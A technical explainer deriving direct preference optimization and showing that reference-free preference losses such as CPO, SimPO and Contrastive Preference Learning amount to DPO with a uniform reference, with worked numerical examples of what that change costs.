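# Reference-Free Preference Objectives as DPO with a Uniform Reference Distribution

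## From preference pairs to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human or another model has judged one response better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to move the language model toward high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function that an ordinary training loop can minimize. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, the developers of Llama 3 Instruct, the Tülu models and Nemotron 4 all used DPO or a variant of it.

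The DPO loss compares the model being trained with a fixed model called the reference policy. The reference policy comes from a penalty in the RLHF objective, and the derivation below shows how it enters the loss.

### How a language model scores a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

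$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses, the model has the name "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and the symbol $\pi$.

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue and the response is "Blue light scatters", which takes three tokens plus a marker for the end. If the model assigns these the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09. Practitioners work with the logarithm instead, partly because, as Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, explains, a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

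$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=-0.69-0.22-1.39-0.11=-2.41.$$

This sum is the log-likelihood of the response, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. It is never above zero, and each additional token lowers it or leaves it unchanged. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-likelihood of −69.3 nats but may still be excellent.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues text. To get a model that answers requests, developers apply supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over prompts $x$ paired with good responses $y$. The prompt's tokens are used only as context and don't count toward the loss. The resulting model follows instructions in the expected format and is the usual starting model for preference training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the responses in its data, but its loss has no term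 for responses that should become less likely.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons supply that missing information. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere and concludes that "it's basically just physics". The annotator picks the first, which gives a preference pair: the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. One of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a human preferred. In most recent work with DPO, a strong language model supplies the labels.

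To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how judgements arise. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $i$'s share of the two strengths. With strengths 3 and 1, the first item wins three comparisons out of four. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns it into a score $r$ that can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the first response's share by its own strength then gives

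$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r$ is the reward. A reward difference of 0 gives a win probability of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives 0.731. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it. Human judgements need not follow this formula. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

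We then fit a reward model by choosing $r$ to maximize the probability of the recorded judgements, which means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. A pair contributes 0.313 to the loss if the reward model orders it correctly by a margin of 1, and 1.313 if the order is wrong by the same margin.

### The KL-regularized objective

RLHF maximizes the reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this constraint. First, the reward model was trained only on certain kinds of responses, mostly those of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable on others. Second, a policy trained only to maximize the reward may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

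Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a precise answer, a vague answer and a refusal. A starting model that gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an entropy of 1.03 nats. Entropy is highest, at $\log 3=1.10$ nats, when the three responses are equally likely, and it is 0 when a policy always gives the same response.

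The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If training moves the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence of the new policy from the starting model is 0.396 nats. The divergence of the starting model from the new policy is 0.365 nats, so the order of the arguments matters.

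The KL-regularized objective of RLHF combines reward and divergence:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the starting model itself, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of divergence. Before DPO, developers usually maximized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the policy as it trains.

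The results below are for the three-response example with $\beta=1$ and rewards of 2 for the precise answer, 1 for the vague one and 0 for the refusal.

| Probabilities (precise, vague, refusal) | Expected reward | KL from start | Objective | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 (starting model) | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 1.03 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.500 | 0.396 | 1.104 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0 |
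| 0.471, 0.433, 0.096 | 1.375 | 0.232 | 1.143 | 0.94 |

A policy that always gives the precise answer gets the highest reward. It also gets the lowest total, because the starting model gave that answer only a fifth of the time. The last row shows the highest total any policy can achieve.

### The optimum in closed form

That row comes from a formula which was known before DPO and on which DPO depends. Since the divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the objective for one prompt is the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ gathers everything into one logarithm:

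$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values do not sum to 1 over the responses. The sum has the name partition function:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ makes it a distribution, $\pi^*$, and leaves over a term $-\log Z(x)$. The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Hence

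$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then normalized. In the example, the products are $0.2e^2=1.478$, $0.5e=1.359$ and $0.3$. They sum to $Z=3.137$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the last row of the table. Raising $\beta$ to 10 gives the precise answer a probability of 0.22, close to its reference probability of 0.2, while lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 gives it a probability above 0.999.

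Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

### From the optimum to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

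In the example, the log-ratio is 0.857 for the precise answer and −0.143 for the vague one. Adding $\log Z=1.143$ to each recovers the rewards 2 and 1. The partition function $Z$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels. The log-ratios differ by $0.857-(-0.143)=1$, just as the rewards do. We can therefore compute the probability that the precise answer beats the vague one, 0.731, without knowing $Z$.

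Dropping the term loses no generality, as Rafailov and colleagues also proved. Two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives every response a positive probability, each family of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$.

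It remains to put the policy in training in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and to fit it to the recorded judgements, just as one would fit a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

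The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response. Computing the loss takes four log-likelihoods per pair, two from each model, and no sampling.

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model. Neither is strictly true of a neural network trained on a finite dataset, so Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO trades reward against divergence when the true reward is known. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, had it continue the openings of reviews, and used a sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence from the reference, beating even PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores. The more positive continuation won every comparison in the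 training data, so DPO did well even without the randomness in the labels that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. On the harder task of summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

### What the reference policy does in the loss

A rearrangement in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) separates the two models. The argument of $\sigma$ equals

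$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

and the second logarithm is a constant for each pair, fixed before training begins. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-likelihood of −40 and the loser −35. The constant is then −5: the reference policy makes the loser about 148 times as probable as the winner. Suppose further that training has brought the policy to −38 for the winner and −39 for the loser, a log-ratio of +1. The bracket is $1-(-5)=6$. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.6 and the pair's loss is 0.437.

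DPO scores a response by how much more or less likely it is under the policy than under the reference policy, not by its likelihood alone. At the first step, when the two policies are the same model, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2=0.693$, however much the log-likelihoods of its two responses differ.

The gradient for a single pair shows where this makes a difference in training:

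$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the winner's log-likelihood up relative to the loser's. Because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is frozen, it drops out of the bracket and survives only in the weight in front. That weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start and has fallen to 0.354 for the pair above; it shrinks as the policy improves on the reference policy's ordering. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

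No term in the loss measures the KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as only implicit, through the use of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The loss also doesn't fix any single log-likelihood, since it depends on a difference. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert points to a training run of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap between winners and losers widened while the winners' log-likelihood could still drift down.

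A simple implementation of DPO runs the policy and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ side by side, which doubles the memory, although developers can avoid this by computing the reference log-likelihoods once and storing them. Several later losses, including contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO), omit $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and score a response from the policy's own log-probabilities. But DPO's log-ratio came from a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so removing it raises the question of what these losses optimize. The common theoretical answer is that they are still DPO, with a uniform distribution over responses as the reference policy.

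## DPO with a uniform reference: what is derived and what is lost

Consider a prompt with a finite number $N$ of possible responses. A uniform reference gives each of them probability $1/N$, so the argument of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{1/N}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{1/N}=\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

Each log-ratio contributes a term $\beta\log N$, and the subtraction removes both. What remains is the bare reference-free loss:

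$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bare}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

It is "bare" compared with CPO, which adds a supervised term, and SimPO, which adds length normalization and a target margin. $N$ must be finite because no distribution gives infinitely many responses the same positive probability. Capping the response length makes $N$ finite, but text of varying length causes another difficulty, which arises with SimPO.

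The implicit reward of a response is now $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, its scaled log-likelihood. In the pair from the previous section, training turned a five-nat lead for the loser into a one-nat lead for the winner. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437, while the bare loss falls from 0.974 to 0.644. The DPO loss depends on the six-nat change since the start of training, whereas the bare loss depends only on the winner's current one-nat lead.

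### The maximum-entropy objective

The same substitution works in the KL-regularized objective from which DPO came. For a uniform reference,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{1/N}=\log N-H(\pi).$$

The three-response starting model of the previous section had an entropy of 1.03 nats, so its divergence from uniform is $1.10-1.03=0.07$ nats. Since $\log N$ is a constant, penalizing divergence from uniform is the same as rewarding entropy, and the objective becomes

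$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\beta H(\pi).$$

This is the maximum-entropy objective, which reinforcement learning researchers used long before DPO. Its optimum is the earlier closed form with the reference factor gone:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the link between this objective and the bare loss by starting directly from the entropy term and following the derivation of DPO line by line. The optimum above gives $r=\beta\log\pi^*+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is now the sum in the denominator. As before, $\log Z$ cancels, so fitting the recorded judgements by maximum likelihood is the same as minimizing the bare loss.

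They also carry over the proof that the implicit reward loses no generality. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward function leaves the preferences unchanged and gives $\beta\log\pi$ for some policy $\pi$. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta=1$. Then $\log Z=2.41$, and the shifted rewards are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41. Their exponentials are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which sum to 1, so the shifted rewards are the log-likelihoods of a policy.

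How much of $\pi^*$ does the loss determine from actual comparisons? Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $p$, and write $d$ for $\beta\log(\pi(y_1\mid x)/\pi(y_2\mid x))$. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest at $\sigma(d)=p$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, that means $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. Each compared pair therefore fixes one ratio of probabilities. If the comparisons link all $N$ responses, directly or through intermediates, the ratios and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 leave $\pi^*$ as the only solution.

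Preference datasets compare very few of the possible responses to a prompt, and many contain only one pair per prompt. If annotators compare only A and B, the loss requires B to be $e$ times as probable as A but doesn't determine the probability of C. DPO also leaves C's probability undetermined. The equivalence with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is exact, but it applies to an ideal optimum. The probabilities a network assigns to uncompared responses depend on its starting weights and on how training generalizes.

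### A bonus for improbable responses

The uniform reference preserves the closed form and the cancellation of $Z$, but the target no longer depends on the starting model. The formula for $\pi^*$ does not contain $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so two very different starting models have the same optimum if the rewards are the same.

A short identity measures the change. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi$, and inserting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ splits it in two:

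$$H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term on the right is minus the KL divergence. Multiplying by $\beta$ and adding the expected reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\beta H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

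This holds for every policy, provided $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives each response a positive probability. The right-hand side is the ordinary RLHF objective with a bonus of $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ added to the reward. Dropping the reference is therefore the same as keeping it and adding a bonus that is larger for responses the starting model rarely gives.

Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, again with $\beta=1$.

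| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Bonus | Optimum, starting model as reference | Optimum, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

With the starting model as reference, C becomes six times as probable as before but is still rare, whereas with a uniform reference it becomes the usual response. By the identity, C leads A by 2 in reward and by another 4.5 in bonus, so most of C's advantage comes from its low probability under the starting model. The uniform-reference optimum lies 2.83 nats from the starting model, compared with 0.12 for the optimum that uses the starting model as reference. On the ordinary RLHF objective, the uniform-reference optimum scores −1.25, below the 0.11 that the starting model scores without any training.

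The role of $\beta$ changes too. A large $\beta$ keeps the optimum close to the starting model in DPO, but moves it close to a uniform distribution in the bare loss. Raising $\beta$ to 10 moves the DPO optimum back to about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and the bare-loss optimum to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. Values of $\beta$ tuned for one loss therefore can't be carried over to the other. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, which a later section covers, the best value was 0.01 for DPO and 100 for the bare loss.

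Whether the bonus does harm depends on why a response was improbable. C might be an excellent answer that the starting model had not learned to give. But nearly all improbable token strings are gibberish, and there are very many of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a fixed length of 100 tokens, $\log N$ is 1,082 nats. If one response is good and all others have reward 0, the good one needs a reward of $1{,}082\,\beta$ to reach a probability of one half under a uniform reference. If the reference is instead the starting model, and it gives that response a log-likelihood of −69.3, the reward needed is only $69.3\,\beta$. Most of what a language model has learned is which strings are language, and under a uniform reference the reward would have to supply that knowledge again.

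In practice, a model trained with the bare loss can remain fluent because developers start training from the fine-tuned weights and stop after a limited number of steps, and because the preference pairs contain no random strings. Its link to the starting model comes from the initialization and the training procedure, since the objective no longer provides one.

### Why the reference is called a prior

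Discussions of these losses often call the uniform reference a uniform or uninformative prior. The term comes from Bayesian inference, which multiplies a prior distribution by a factor for how well each possibility fits the evidence, then normalizes the result to get a posterior. The closed form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ has the same shape. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. The evidence here is the assumption that the model is optimal for the given reward. Maximizing the KL-regularized objective then amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for any positive $\beta$ and notes that the result was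 already known in earlier work on control as inference.

In the worked example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 90. The evidence multiplies them by $e^2=7.39$, which gives posterior odds of about 1 to 12. With a uniform prior, the odds start at 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives posterior odds of 7.39 to 1.

Korbak and colleagues developed this reading to explain why RLHF needs a KL penalty. Without one, they point out, the optimal policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the training procedure explores every response. In their account, the penalty also preserves the fluency and diversity of the original model. With a uniform reference, the entropy term still gives every response some probability for any finite rewards and positive $\beta$, so the optimal policy can't collapse onto one response. But a uniform reference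 doesn't preserve fluency, because it contains no information about language.

In one of their examples, the only requirement on a dialogue system is that it never curse. The Bayesian target removes every response that contains a curse and leaves the others in their original proportions, so the system otherwise talks as before. With a uniform prior instead, the target becomes a uniform distribution over all strings without a curse, nearly all of which are meaningless.

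A third prior, between these two, reflects knowledge of language but does not depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues derive it by scoring a response on how well the prompt can be inferred from it, $\beta\log p(x\mid y)$. By Bayes' theorem, $p(x\mid y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)/p(y)$. The factor $p(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels, which leaves the DPO loss with the unconditional probability $p(y)$ as the reference. Here a fixed language model supplies $p(y)$, so a response scores high if the prompt makes it much more likely than it would be on its own.

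### The `reference_free` option in software

The uniform-reference reading also appears in code. The DPO implementation that Rafailov and colleagues released has a `reference_free` switch, which sets the reference model's log-ratio to zero and so yields the bare loss. Other libraries adopted the switch. According to a comment on this parameter in Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss*, which the company based on Hugging Face's TRL library, the function will then "implicitly use a reference model that assigns equal probability to all responses".

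In the original code, the switch changes the loss but not the logged rewards, which still subtract the log-likelihoods of the supplied reference model. A developer who turns it on therefore sees DPO's implicit reward in the logs while optimizing a different one.

TRL no longer offers the reference-free option. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* manual page listed it for version 0.9.4, turned off by default, but the August 2026 edition does not. If a user supplies no reference model, TRL uses the model's own initial state as the reference, so the training is still ordinary DPO. The documentation of EasyDeL, another training library, includes a `reference_free` setting for what it calls a reference-free variant of DPO.

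The older TRL manual also states that the reference model is ignored as $\beta$ approaches 0, which is a different limit from making the reference uniform. In the worked example with $\beta=0.1$, response C has probability above 0.999 under either reference because the reward differences outweigh the prior. At $\beta=1$, changing the reference moves C's probability from 0.06 to 0.67.

### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

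So far $\pi$ could be any distribution over the $N$ responses. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so its policy class, the set of distributions it can represent, may not include $\pi^*$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds in that case. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express and $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$. With $r^*$ as the true reward and $p_{ij}(r)$ as the Bradley–Terry probability that $i$ beats $j$, DPO selects

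$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{i,j}n_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big).$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to fit some pairs badly, and it fits the frequent ones best. This result depends only on the logistic form of the loss, so it also applies to the bare loss, where rewards have the form $\beta\log\pi$.

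Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample uses a uniform reference, so it applies unchanged to the bare loss. It has three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the probability of response 1 or response 2 without lowering the other. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. They prove the failure for large $\beta$, but it also occurs at $\beta=1$, the value used for the figures below.

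| Policy | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Loss minimized, only 1 against 3 compared | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Loss minimized, only 1 against 2 compared | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Maximum-entropy objective, true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the data correctly show response 1 beating response 3 by a reward difference of 1. Setting $\theta=1$ fits that difference exactly, but it takes probability from the best response, and the expected reward falls below its starting value. This happens even without noise or a shortage of data, and a few comparisons of the other pairs would not prevent it as long as comparisons of 1 against 3 dominate. The last row shows the result of optimizing the maximum-entropy objective directly within the same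 policy class. The loss and the objective are therefore no longer equivalent when the policy class is too small.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable variables to the implicit rewards so that the policy doesn't have to account for every reward difference by itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gain is consistent with their diagnosis but doesn't establish that a restricted policy class caused DPO's lower accuracy, and these runs used an ordinary reference model rather than a uniform one.

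Their geometric analysis depends on that reference. If the starting model is the reference, a large $\beta$ keeps the optimum close to a distribution the network already represents, and one can approximate the problem around that distribution. With a uniform reference and a real language model, a large $\beta$ pulls the optimum away from the starting model, so one can no longer use that approximation.

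Restricting the model class can favor either DPO or RLHF, depending on which model is restricted. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and measure each result by the KL-regularized objective under the true reward. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum, the two methods perform equally well. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better, and collecting new pairs during training may not close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it fits the policy without relying on a flawed reward model. This case is realistic, and they cite a system that paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.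 When both are too limited, either method can win.

With a uniform reference, RLHF becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on a learned reward, and DPO becomes the bare loss. Shi and colleagues' assumption that the compared responses are drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ transfers badly, because annotators would have to judge random strings, whereas real pairs come from language models. The source of the pairs does not affect the optimum if the policy can represent any distribution and the comparisons link all the responses. It does affect the optimum for a restricted policy, because the frequency of each comparison influences which reward differences the policy gets right.

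## Contrastive Preference Learning: log-likelihood as an advantage

The bare reference-free loss can also be derived without a reference policy. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues published this derivation in *Contrastive Preference Learning* in October 2023, five months after DPO. They were mainly interested in robot control, and they started from a different assumption about what people judge when they compare two pieces of behavior. In their derivation, the log-likelihood of a response is an advantage, which measures how far a choice falls short of optimal behavior.

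### Preferences based on regret

In robot control, annotators compare segments, which are short sequences of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. Most earlier methods assumed that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Hejna and colleagues give a case where this assumption fails. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the robot moves toward the goal in one segment and away from it in the other, without reaching it in either. Both partial returns are 0, so a model based on partial return predicts that annotators will choose at random.

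The alternative is to assume that people judge a segment by its regret, the amount it gives up compared with optimal behavior. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the total an optimal policy expects to collect from there on, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total if the policy first takes action $a$ and then behaves optimally. The advantage function is the difference:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

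The sum of the advantages over a segment is the negated regret, and the Bradley–Terry model uses this sum as the segment's score. For a robot, moving toward its goal has a higher advantage than moving away from it, even if the segment ends before the robot arrives.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier evidence that regret fits a dataset of human preferences better than partial return does, and says partial return remains popular because it is simpler to learn from. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes evaluators know the advantage function or can estimate it. This assumption is plausible for someone watching a robot arm approach a drawer, but less so for someone judging the first half of a difficult proof.

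### From advantages to log-probabilities

The next step applies the maximum-entropy optimum of the previous section to one action at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) sets out the "soft" versions of $Q$ and $V$, which count entropy as well as reward. If action $a$ always leads from $s$ to the same next state $s'$, and later rewards count in full, they satisfy

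$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The soft value is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a partition function, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

For example, suppose the robot is two moves from the goal with two moves left, the goal is worth 2, and $\beta=1$. After a move toward the goal, the value is $\log(e^2+1)=2.13$. After a move away, the robot can no longer reach the goal, so the value is just the entropy of the last move, $\log 2=0.69$. The starting state has value $\log(e^{2.13}+e^{0.69})=2.34$. The two advantages are −0.21 and −1.65, and their exponentials, 0.81 and 0.19, are the optimal policy's probabilities for the two moves. The regret model predicts that annotators pick the move toward the goal 81% of the time, while partial return predicts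 50%.

Hejna and colleagues substitute $\beta\log\pi$ for the advantage in the preference model and fit the policy by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\beta\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)\Big],$$

where plus and minus mark the preferred and the rejected segment. Their general version discounts later steps, but their experiments do not.

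For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The token log-probabilities of a complete response then sum to $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and the formula becomes the bare reference-free loss. Each token-level advantage equals $r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum over the response, leaving $r(x,y)-V^*(x)$.

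Contrastive Preference Learning has no reference policy because it uses entropy as the regularizer, not because it uses advantages. With a KL penalty, the same steps give $A^*=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and a multi-step version of DPO. Hejna and colleagues recover ordinary DPO by treating a whole response as one action and comparing only responses to the same prompt. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) builds on the version with a reference for control tasks where some behavior is unsafe.

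### What normalization fixes

Unlike rewards, log-probabilities can't all shift by the same constant, because the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. A soft advantage function must satisfy the same normalization condition, $\sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta}=1$. Enforcing this condition on a separate advantage network would be intractable in large action spaces, but a policy satisfies it automatically.

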